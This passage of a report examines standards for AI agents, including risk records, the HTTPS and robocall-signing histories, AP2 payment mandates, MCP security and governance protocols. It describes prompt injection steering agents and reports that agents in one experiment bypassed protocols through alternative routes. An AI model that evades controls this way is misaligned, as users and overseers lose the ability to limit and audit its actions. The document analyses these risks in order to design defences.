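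A technical split looks less likely now, given what Chinese companies have adopted, and it would be easier to repair. If a Shanghai supplier's scheduling agent used a different message format, a translator could convert the request for a free hour on Friday.

A legal split is harder to bridge than a technical one. Suppose China and the EU each accepted only agents whose identity an approved national body had confirmed. A supplier's agent on one side could understand a request from the other and still have to refuse it because the sender lacked approval, and translating between protocols wouldn't fix that. Identity rules are therefore a better early sign that separate systems are forming than the number of national protocols.

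Rules for AI have already multiplied. Faveri and colleagues cite 2024 collections of over 200 US state and federal AI laws and regulations and over 1,400 AI-related international standards. Many of these cover different subjects and do not conflict, so the totals exaggerate the problem. But a small company that sells the same hiring agent in three countries may have to test and document it three times, which a large competitor can more easily afford.

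Some separation between countries' standards lets governments set their own limits on what agents may do, and makes a flaw in one country's system less likely to reach everyone else's. A single worldwide standard would also be a more valuable target for an intelligence agency that wanted to weaken it.

### One risk record for several legal systems

Wasi and colleagues want to reduce the duplicated paperwork while leaving each country's law alone. They propose that every AI system carry a machine-readable record of its risks in a common format, like a nutrition label that software can read. For a hiring agent, a shortened record along these lines might look like this:

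```json
{
  "model_id": "ShortlistAgent-3",
  "purpose": "Choosing job applicants to interview",
  "bias_metrics": {
    "disparate_impact_ratio": 0.80,
    "equalized_odds_gap": 0.00
  },
  "limitations": ["Not tested for part-time jobs"],
  "regulatory_alignment": {
    "eu_ai_act_risk_tier": "high_risk"
  }
}
```

A full record would also cover the origin of the data, energy use, known security weaknesses and the results of tests.

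The proposal standardises how companies report a result, not what result is acceptable, so regulators could use the same record with either measure of bias. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 40 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified. The agent shortlists 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, which gives 32 women and 40 men. Women's selection rate is 0.80 of men's (32% ÷ 40%), which a regulator concerned with equal outcomes might question. A regulator concerned with equal treatment of qualified people might be satisfied, because qualified women and men had the same chance of being shortlisted.

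The format cannot guarantee that the numbers are true, because a company can sign a record that contains false claims, as it can with A2A's agent cards. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to rerun the tests on the same data and to check systems again after release. Certifiers would withdraw a certificate if the system's behaviour drifted away from its record. These checks cost much more than filling in a form, so most of the expense of proving that a system is safe would remain.

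Critics also worry that fixed formats will lag behind the technology and favour large companies that can afford audits. Wasi and colleagues reply that a stable core with optional additions can keep up, and that small companies already suffer more from having to satisfy several incompatible sets of rules. This reply is convincing only if governments accept the common record in place of their own forms, because otherwise small companies would have one more document to prepare.

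Agents add a difficulty that the proposal does not solve. A record describes a system at one moment, but an agent's abilities change whenever its user connects another MCP server. The hiring agent might pass every test and then gain an email tool the next day. The servers can also change without notice, as many in Kraishan's census had. A useful record for an agent would have to list its scaffolding, tools and permissions as well as its model, and be updated whenever any of them changed. Software could produce that list, but somebody would still have to decide which changes require new tests.

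Governments could spread the record through public purchasing, as happened with lists of software components, without needing a treaty. Purchasing agencies could also test cheaply whether the record works. Agencies in two countries could assess the same 50 agents, half with the common record and half with the usual documents, with a few false entries planted in each set. If assessors using the record finished sooner but missed more of the false entries than those using the usual documents, the record would make approval easier but not safer.

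## Have standards made other technologies safer?

People have used standards to try to make the web, the phone network and factories safer. Researchers can usually tell how widely companies adopted these standards, but showing that the standards reduced harm is much harder.

### How the web became encrypted

The designers of TCP/IP built it for researchers who mostly trusted one another. Neither it nor HTTP, the web's original protocol, encrypts data. Anyone who runs a network that carries an HTTP page can read or change the page, so the operator of a café's wifi could collect passwords that customers send over HTTP. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted connection. The website also presents a certificate, a signed file that ties its encryption key to its web address, so the browser can tell it has reached the right site.

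Engineers published the standard for HTTPS in 2000. For years, its main users were sites that took payments, because the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues explain that other site owners had to buy a certificate and complete a notoriously difficult set-up to use HTTPS, and lost almost nothing if they went without it. Felt, Barnes and colleagues found in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default in February 2017, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all.

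By then, several changes had made HTTPS cheaper to adopt and harder to avoid. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, gave certificates away and automated getting one. It had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Early that year, Firefox and Chrome began to warn people who were about to type a password or card number into an HTTP page, so sites that stayed on HTTP risked scaring off visitors. The US government had also ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. HTTPS went from a clear minority to a clear majority on the government's domains, according to 18F (2017), a federal technology team.

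The number of top sites that used HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017. The digital rights group EFF (2017), which campaigned for the change, reported that about half of internet traffic used HTTPS in February 2017, and that 66% of page loads did by the end of the year.

It is hard to say how much each change contributed. The password warnings came too late to explain most of the doubling, although some site owners may have switched early because they expected the warnings. The evidence that the federal order helped is stronger. Private sites could get the same free certificates and their visitors used the same browsers, yet 18F found that government sites had overtaken them. But federal agencies also had government technologists to help them switch, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

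*An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) examined the million most popular sites and found secure settings on about 90% of them and the best available settings on about 40%. Much of this came from hosting services that apply secure settings to every customer's site, so site owners did not need to become experts. People who set up their own servers were still much less likely to configure them securely.

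None of these figures measures how many crimes encryption prevented. Eavesdropping and tampering probably fell, though, because a network cannot read an encrypted page or alter it undetected as long as the encryption is mathematically sound. HTTPS protects much less against other attacks. Felt and colleagues point out that an attacker can still exploit a flaw in a site's own pages. A fraudster can also get a certificate for a fraudulent site.

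### Three slower standards

Other parts of the communications system needed similar protection but got it more slowly. The table's adoption figures for DNSSEC and RPKI come from Bucknall and colleagues. Its figure for phone calls comes from *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) by TransNexus, a company that sells the technology.

| Standard | What others can check | Adoption | Who pays | Who benefits |
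|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | That the internet address given for a name is genuine | Under 10% | Owners of names, and services that look names up | People who visit those names |
| RPKI | That a network has permission to receive traffic for a block of addresses | About 50% | Network operators | The holders of those addresses and everyone who contacts them |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Which phone company vouches for a caller's number | 54.8% of calls | Phone companies | People who receive calls |

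To reach a bank's website, a browser first looks up the numerical address behind the bank's name. Networks then pass the data along routes that they announce to one another. An attacker who fakes the address or the route can divert the customer's traffic. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, adds a signature to the lookup result. RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce a route to it.

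DNSSEC and RPKI each work only if two groups act. Under DNSSEC, a domain owner who signs a name gains nothing until lookup services check the signatures, and those services gain little from checking while few owners sign. HTTPS avoided this problem because browsers could already check certificates, so a site's visitors were protected as soon as its owner switched. RPKI may have spread further than DNSSEC because one large network that rejects false routes also protects the smaller networks that rely on it.

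The adoption figures don't show how many attacks either standard has stopped. Unlike page encryption, a signature protects only if someone checks it, so 50% coverage doesn't imply half the protection.

### Why signed calls did not end robocalls

Fraudsters often fake the number that appears on a phone's screen, for example by showing a bank's. STIR/SHAKEN makes the phone company where a call starts sign the number and attach a grade:

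- **A:** the company knows the customer and has verified their right to use the number.
- **B:** it knows the customer but has not verified the number.
- **C:** it can't vouch for the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad.

The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

A 2019 US law required phone companies to use the system by June 2021, with exceptions for smaller companies. More than five years after that deadline, nearly half of calls still arrive without a signature. One reason is that signatures travel only over internet-based phone networks, so a call that crosses an older network loses its signature. Seven of the largest carriers signed 84% of the calls between them in the first half of 2025, according to TNS (2025), which sells services to phone companies. The Record's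 *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules* reports that many smaller companies have not fully adopted the system.

Meanwhile, robocallers got more of their calls signed. In *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024) studied calls to phone numbers set up only to attract unwanted calls. The signed share rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024, and the most common grade was A.

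A valid signature does not make the claim true, as is also the case with A2A's agent cards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, found that one company had given grade A to 3,978 robocalls with a faked number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, also cites a bankers' association's finding that more than half of 12,900 calls faking the numbers of banks, shops and health care providers had grade A or B.

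The companies' incentives help explain this. A phone company earns money from the calls it carries, including fraudulent ones, while the victims are often another company's customers. It must also pay for the signing system, and the 2019 law stops it from billing customers separately for this, according to the call-blocking company Robokiller (2019).

A call's grade gives some indication of whether it is a robocall. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of grade A calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of grade C calls. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave grade A to 71% of the calls they signed, so a company that trusted every A would let most of those calls through.

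Sources disagree on whether the standard reduced harm. Kushen, of the consumer group CALPIRG, reports that scam robocalls fell from 2.1 billion to 1.1 billion a month in the first year of the mandate. Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that total US robocalls, including legal ones, have stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year for five years. Prasad and colleagues saw robocalls fall by 25–50% on their lines over about five years, but could not attribute the fall to any single cause.

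Britain offers a rough comparison because it did not adopt STIR/SHAKEN. Commsrisk's *Fewer Complaints about Nuisance Calls, but Which Controls Were Responsible?* compares British and American complaints about automated calls from August 2020 to September 2023. Complaints fell by a similar proportion in both countries. American complaints had also been falling quickly before the 2019 law. Complaints are a poor guide to the number of calls, since most people never complain, and Britain took other steps that may have worked. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to credit the signatures with much of the American decline.

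Enforcement against particular callers may have done more. About 99% of the robocall campaigns that US regulators investigated in one project stopped after enforcement began. Some would probably have ended anyway, because the investigation came an average of 387 days after the first recorded call. The investigated campaigns also made only about 5.5% of the robocalls in the study.

A few companies seem to carry most illegal calls. One analysis cited by the FCC linked 80% of them to 25 carriers, out of nearly 11,000 companies in the FCC's database. STI-GA, the industry body that controls access to signing certificates, removed many companies in 2025 after government action (STI-GA, 2026), but the FCC says many bad ones remain. In May 2026, the FCC proposed making phone companies investigate the businesses that send them calls and refuse service to those that pass on illegal calls.

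### Do certified workplaces have fewer injuries?

OHSAS 18001 and its successor, ISO 45001, are standards for managing safety at work. Among other things, a certified company has to look for hazards, train its staff and investigate accidents, and an auditor checks that it does. Neither standard sets a maximum number of injuries. The European standard on how AI providers should manage quality is a similar kind of standard, so the track record of workplace safety certification is relevant to AI even though the dangers are different.

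*Enhancing OSH Performance* compares 100 organisations and finds fewer injuries and deaths in those certified to ISO 45001. But the certified organisations might have been safer to begin with, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to determine whether OHSAS 18001 certification made US workplaces safer or whether safer workplaces were more likely to seek it. Safer workplaces were indeed more likely to seek certification, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that sells certificates. The researchers then matched roughly 300 certified workplaces with uncertified ones of similar size in the same industries. According to a summary by BSI, which also sells certificates, injuries and illnesses at the certified workplaces fell by 20% relative to the matched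 group, and the effect was similar for minor and serious cases.

For example, suppose both groups average 50 injuries a year at the start, and better machinery across the industry then brings the uncertified group down to 45. If certification cuts injuries by 20%, the certified group would fall to 36 (45 × 0.8). The researchers would credit certification with only nine of the 14 fewer injuries in that group.

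Matching cannot remove every difference between certified and uncertified companies. A new manager who cares about safety might both seek a certificate and replace dangerous machines, in which case injuries would have fallen even without the certificate. Results from other countries are less encouraging. Among 5,147 Spanish companies, certification was only loosely related to accident rates and was more common in dangerous industries. The American study is reasonable evidence that a management standard can reduce harm, but a certificate alone does little to show that a workplace is safe.

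### Four conditions, applied to agents

Web encryption succeeded because engineers had a working fix, outsiders could test who used it, a few companies could change the default for everyone, and site owners eventually faced consequences for refusing. The table applies these conditions to two problems with agents.

| Condition | Web encryption | Logins on MCP servers | Resistance to prompt injection |
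|---|---|---|---|
| A known fix | Encryption and certificates | OAuth | None that is reliable |
| A test for compliance | Connect to the site | Send a request without an access token | Try known attacks on one version of a model |
| A party able to change the default | Browser makers and hosting services | Makers of the official kits and the main agent apps | Model developers, but only in part |
| A cost for refusing | Warnings that put off visitors | None in MCP's rules, which make logins optional | Unhappy customers, if they notice |

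The methods that spread HTTPS across the web seem able to solve the problem of logins too. Bucknall and colleagues suggest close equivalents of all three changes that spread HTTPS: free tools that scan and certify MCP servers, software kits that by default warn users before an agent connects to an unverified server, and government agencies or large companies that insist on verified servers. They add that these measures can only spread protections already written into the specification.

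If an agent app warned about every server without a login, its users would soon learn to click past the message, because many of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found without logins were harmless demonstrations. Browser makers first added warnings to pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, where the danger was clearest. An agent app could likewise start with servers that can send money or email.

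Timing also matters, because somebody must later repair or cut off every insecure server that developers publish, as MCP's old registration flaw showed.

Prompt injection fails the first condition, and that undermines the others. A test of HTTPS checks for a method that engineers understand, so the result remains informative until someone changes the site's settings or finds a flaw in the method. But if an agent resists 990 of 1,000 planted instructions in a test, an attacker can still keep rewording instructions until another one works. The score may also be out of date within months, when the company replaces the model or the user connects another tool. A rule requiring every agent to "resist prompt injection" would resemble grade A on a phone call, because outsiders could not easily check a company's claim to meet it.

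If a developer finds a reliable defence, updates to hosted models could spread it faster than HTTPS spread. Until then, a management standard may be a more realistic example to follow. It could require a company to limit what its agents can reach, test them after each change and investigate incidents, much as a factory does with dangerous machines. Researchers could estimate the effect of OHSAS 18001 because the US government surveys workplace injuries in a common format. There is no comparable survey for agents, so a certificate for agent safety could spread for years before anyone knew whether certified companies had fewer incidents.

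Even where a fix exists, the hardest condition to meet may be that companies can refuse unsafe connections without putting themselves at a disadvantage. An agent app that rejects servers without logins loses tools that a competitor still offers, just as a phone company that turns away suspicious calls loses revenue. The makers of the largest apps could avoid this by adopting the same rule at about the same time, as Firefox and Chrome did with their password warnings, or a government could impose the rule on all of them.

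## Which safety measures could an agent protocol carry?

A protocol can support a safety measure if the measure depends on information that one program sends and another can check. For example, a payment company can compare a charge with a $200 spending limit, but no field in a message can show that an agent is being careful with money.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue for building such checks around agents as well as training the models to behave. They compare this to road safety, where even well-trained drivers need traffic lights and speed limits. The table lists six candidate measures. Several of them need a hash, which is a short code calculated from a piece of data. If anyone alters the data, the code no longer matches.

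| Measure | What the message must contain | Who checks it | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | An identifier, signed with the agent's secret key | The service that the agent contacts | That the agent or its owner means well |
| Limited, revocable authority | Signed limits on amount, recipient and time, and a way to cancel them | The service or payment company | That the agent chose well within the limits |
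| Human approval | A signature that covers the exact action | The service that carries out the action | That the person understood what they approved |
| Tamper-evident log | The hash of the previous entry in each new one | An auditor | That the entries are true or complete |
| Pinned tool version | The hash of the version that the user approved | The client | That the approved version was safe |
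| Incident report | The agent's identifier, the action, the time and the harm | Whoever receives the reports | That the report is true, or that no report means no incident |

Some of these measures help even if only one company adopts them. Chan and colleagues give human oversight as an example. An agent's identifier, however, is useful only if other companies recognise it.

### Who is behind the agent?

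When a user uses OAuth to give an agent access to a service, the service can already link the agent's actions to that user's account. But Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token works for only one service. It cannot show that the same agent caused trouble at three different shops, or that an agent split a harmful job among several helpers. An identifier that the agent carries across services and passes on to its helpers could show both.

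The identifier doesn't have to reveal the owner's name. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's number plate, which the authorities can trace to a driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when a court requires it, much as internet providers do with their customers' details.

NIST has proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project would test the standards in a laboratory with commercial products and produce a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In a later post based on the comments, NIST says many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. If so, agents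 need better use of existing standards at least as much as they need new ones.

A valid identity does not prove good intentions, as the robocalls signed with grade A showed. A certificate of an agent's good behaviour can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one, probably because dubious sites had more to gain from it. Identity mainly helps people find the owner of an agent after it has done harm, and the prospect of being found may deter some people.

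### A train ticket for up to $200

AP2, the protocol for proving permission to pay, is the most detailed attempt to build limited authority into a protocol. Suppose the budget meeting is in another city, and the user lets an agent spend up to $200 on a train ticket without asking again.

The agent's authority comes from mandates, which are signed statements of what it may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay and goes to the payment provider, such as a digital wallet. Each starts out "open", with limits but no particular purchase. A shortened open payment mandate, adapted from the example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, might look like this:

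```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 20000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "rail_1", "name": "Example Rail" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxbbt..."
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "x": "QpSyxPQH...", "y": "37HLd7JJ..." } },
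  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957
}
```

`vct` gives the mandate's type and version. The three constraints set a maximum of 20,000 cents, allow payment to only one company, and tie the payment to the matching checkout mandate through its hash. `cnf` holds the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's secret key. `iat` and `exp` are the issue and expiry times in seconds, here one hour apart.

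**The purchase.** AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase made while the user is away, which in this case would go as follows:

1. The user reads the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model behind it, and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs both open mandates.
2. The agent finds a ticket for $184, and the train company sends it a signed description of the order.
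3. The agent's software fills in two "closed" mandates for this exact order and signs them with the agent's key.
4. The payment provider checks the signatures, the recipient and the amount. Since 18,400 is less than 20,000, it releases a payment token for this order.
5. The train company checks the checkout mandate and takes the payment. The company and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

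Suppose a malicious web page misleads the model into choosing a $240 ticket. The payment provider compares the price with the $200 limit in the open mandate, refuses to release a token and returns a signed receipt with an error code. The agent cannot raise the limit, because changing the mandate would invalidate its signature, so it must ask the user for a new approval.

AP2's checks on purchases work even when the model is completely fooled, because ordinary code makes them. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker. If a mandate contains a kind of limit that the checking program does not recognise, the program must refuse the purchase.

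Two purchases are harder to control than one large purchase. The `payment.amount_range` limit applies to each payment separately, so with a $200 limit, two $150 tickets would both pass despite costing $300 together. Under the rules, the agent's software is not supposed to reuse a mandate unless it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Payment providers may also reject the second purchase, but they don't have to. If someone had taken over the agent's software, the user would depend on that optional check. A separate `payment.budget` limit applies to the total of repeated purchases, which is closer to what most people mean by "up to $200".

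The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the amount limit in whole cents but gives `100.50` as an example. It does not state the unit for the budget limit, whose example is `1000.00`. If one company wrote a $200 budget as 20,000 cents and another read the number as dollars, the agent could spend $20,000.

**Revocation.** Twenty minutes after approving the mandate, the user learns that the meeting will be online. AP2 has no message for cancelling a mandate with the payment provider. It recommends the shortest practical expiry time and suggests that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates. An honest agent would stop using the mandate, but a compromised one could keep using it for another 40 minutes.

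Short expiry times do not suit every job. In one AP2 example, an agent waits for the price of a pair of shoes to fall below $100, which could take weeks. To let the user cancel a mandate like this, the protocol could add a revocation message containing the mandate's hash and the user's signature. The payment provider would check for one before releasing each token. Until such a message exists, the user may have to block the whole card.

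Revocation cannot undo a purchase, so a seller such as a train company has to offer a refund. Chan and colleagues note that sellers may resist because they could no longer predict their sales. Easy refunds could also make developers and users less careful, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging for them through insurance.

If the user disputes the $184 charge a month later, an investigator can recalculate the hash of the order, check that it matches both mandates, and check that the receipts refer to those mandates. The records show what limits someone approved, what the agent ordered and what the train company agreed to supply.

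AP2's signed mandates do not show why an agent chose a particular ticket. If a web page had steered the agent towards a slow $184 train when a fast one cost $90, every signature would still be valid. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign for the user, if the company's trusted surface has obtained the user's consent. In that case, the signature proves only that the company vouched for the user's approval. AP2 leaves it to others to decide how long companies must keep these records and how investigators get them.

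### Approvals, logs, pins and reports

A signed mandate gives the payment provider evidence of approval, which a `tools/call` request in MCP lacks. MCP could adopt a similar signature for tools that send money or delete data.

Requiring user approval for every tool call would be a mistake. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and each approval takes ten seconds, the user spends 33 minutes a day approving them and soon stops reading the requests. If only three of the calls spend money or send something outside the company, approving just those takes half a minute. Chan and colleagues warn that people ignore frequent or complicated alerts and tend to trust automated systems too readily. A second model could screen the calls first, but it costs money to run and makes its own mistakes.

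In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes "bought train ticket, $184" to "$84", the hash in the next entry no longer matches. The log's owner could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. Receipts signed by the train company also help, because the agent's owner cannot forge them. But if the agent acts through a program that does not write to the log, the action will be missing even though every hash matches.

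Pinning a tool needs little help from the protocol. A client can calculate a hash of the tool's description when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the hash changes. For a local server, the hash can also cover the code, so a client could have detected the change to the unofficial Postmark server. A remote server's code runs on someone else's computer, where the client can't hash it, so the operator can change what a tool does without changing the hash. Pinning also delays security fixes if the client rejects every new version.

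Incident reports are the least developed of the six measures. Chan and colleagues think they would be particularly useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no AI company can see what happens. If such an agent booked 50 seats and cancelled them all, the train company might be the only one to notice. A standard report could include the agent's identifier and the hash of its mandate, so that investigators could connect complaints from several companies. Attackers could flood the system with false reports, and companies might hide real incidents to protect their reputations. Aviation reduces the second problem by keeping reports confidential.

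### Five protocols and six governance needs

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether a group of agents could govern itself through existing protocols. They examined the specifications of MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004 as of June 2026. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers took six needs from political theory, parliamentary procedure, research on groups of agents, and rules for companies:

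| Need | What a protocol would have to define | Protocols that partly meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join, leave and receive roles | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation | How agents take turns to make and challenge arguments | ACP |
| Voting | How agents combine their preferences into a decision | None |
| Dissent | How the decision record keeps minority views | None |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | None |
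| Audit | A tamper-evident record that lets someone reconstruct the decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

In six of the 30 combinations of protocol and need, the protocol partly met the need, and no protocol fully met any need. The researchers counted only what each specification defines, not what developers can build on top of it.

This standard is strict in places. An MCP server can ask the user a question, but this earned no credit for human escalation because MCP does not define when a decision must go to a person. The results are also dated. MCP got partial credit for audit partly because it had sessions, which the July release removed, and ACP had begun merging into A2A the year before. AP2, whose mandates and receipts are relevant to both human approval and audit, was not among the five.

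Kang and Diponegoro illustrate what existing protocols lack with an example in which five agents decide whether a computer system meets a company's rules. One agent challenges a claim because nobody has shown that the system encrypts its stored data. The agents cast sealed votes, the record includes the objector's reasons, and the decision goes to a vice president if average confidence is below 0.6. Existing protocols could carry all these messages, but only as content that they don't interpret or enforce.

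A shared message format is useful when the sender and receiver belong to different organisations and the receiver has to act on the message. If all five agents in the example belong to one company, it can define the messages itself. Even with only one agent, a shared format is useful for human approval and audit records, because the train company needs proof of approval and an investigator may have to read records from several firms. It is useful for group membership when the group includes outsiders.

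Voting and deliberation meet the test only if agents from different companies make joint decisions, which few seem to do so far. Five agents that run the same model may also share the same mistake, so their unanimous vote may be worth little more than one opinion, and no message format can fix that. Recording dissent takes little effort and could help an investigator, but it is of little use unless agents make decisions as a group.

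Kang and Diponegoro argue for including all six because otherwise every application will invent its own incompatible version. They also cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which governance rules cut collusion between agents from 50% to 5.6%. That result is a reason to have such rules, but not to put them in a shared protocol. Voting and deliberation seem better suited to optional extensions, which an agent that only buys train tickets could ignore. Kang and Diponegoro accept that A2A's extensions could in theory carry all six, but found that nobody had written one for the purpose.

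### Can an agent go around the protocol?

An agent with a command line and the user's card number can buy a $240 ticket on the train company's website without sending any AP2 messages. Agents do take other routes when they can, as they did in the GitHub experiment until the researchers removed the login details those routes needed.

The same remedy works for payments. If the payment provider keeps the card number and releases a token only for a valid mandate, the agent has no card number to type into the website. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes a similar separation for agents that write software, with an untrusted agent, a broker, and a third program that has the authority to act. These designs protect a resource only if its owner closes the other ways in, and agents can also reach services through web pages meant for people. Chan and colleagues suggest drawing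 agents to a separate entrance by making it faster and allowing more requests. They suggest doing this soon, before agents get so good at using ordinary pages that they don't need it.

Where an agent does use structured calls, they are easier to control than an open terminal. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP with the command line on 14 points. It favours MCP on nine, including permissions, audit records and limiting the damage from mistakes. It favours the command line on three (ease of set-up, speed on simple tasks and models' familiarity with it) and rates the other two a tie. In one of its examples, an agent at the command line queries a customer database with an administrator's password, which would also let it delete the data. With MCP, the server keeps the password and gives the agent a tool that can only read the data.

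The comparison overstates MCP's safety advantage because Malik and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, assume a well-configured MCP server and an unrestricted command line. A company could remove much of the danger by giving the command-line agent a read-only database account. Many real MCP servers are also poorly configured, and the comparison credits MCP with human approval, which the protocol recommends but does not require.

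A call to `buy_ticket` with a price of 24,000 has a name and a number that a simple program can check. A terminal command can hide the same purchase inside a script that the agent wrote a minute earlier, so a company has to restrict what the whole terminal can reach. But narrow tools also limit useful work. In the ServiceNow study, agents failed tasks because they lacked the right tool. Malik and colleagues recommend the command line for a developer's own machine and MCP wherever an agent enters somebody else's system. For purchases and customer data, being able to check each call is probably worth the loss of flexibility.

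### Privacy and the cost of checks

A complete record of an agent's actions would reveal where its user travels, what they buy and whom they meet. Chan and colleagues add that losing anonymity could endanger people or discourage whistleblowers, and that a leaked log could help attackers choose valuable targets.

AP2 uses selective disclosure to limit what each company sees. The payment provider learns the price but doesn't have to learn which train the user took. If the user approved three train companies, the agent shows each one only the part of the mandate that names it. In a dispute, investigators can use the order's hash to match the payment to the order. The agent's provider may still see everything, so selective disclosure protects users more from sellers and payment companies than from the company that runs their agent.

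*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering all of them or constantly revealing who owns them. An investigator gives the suspicious agent a text containing a distinctive marker, called a "canary". The company that provides the agent's model then searches its records for the marker to find the account running the agent. In tests, simple markers worked almost every time when the owner was not trying to hide. For owners who try to hide, the researchers designed markers based on meaning, which survive rewording and are hard to filter out without making the agent worse at its job. The method requires the company to keep searchable records, and it offers no obvious way to trace an open-weight model running on its owner's computer.

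Checks also cost money, and a large company can spread the cost over more customers. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company could refuse to recognise identifiers from its competitors' systems, much as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. In AP2, either the agent's provider or the user can sign a mandate. If the provider signs, each seller and payment company must decide whether to trust that provider, and many will accept only well-known providers. If the user signs with a credential from a bank or wallet, one credential works with many agents, and the seller does not need to trust each agent's maker. A start-up would have a better chance when users sign, provided that banks and wallets issue credentials for use with any agent.
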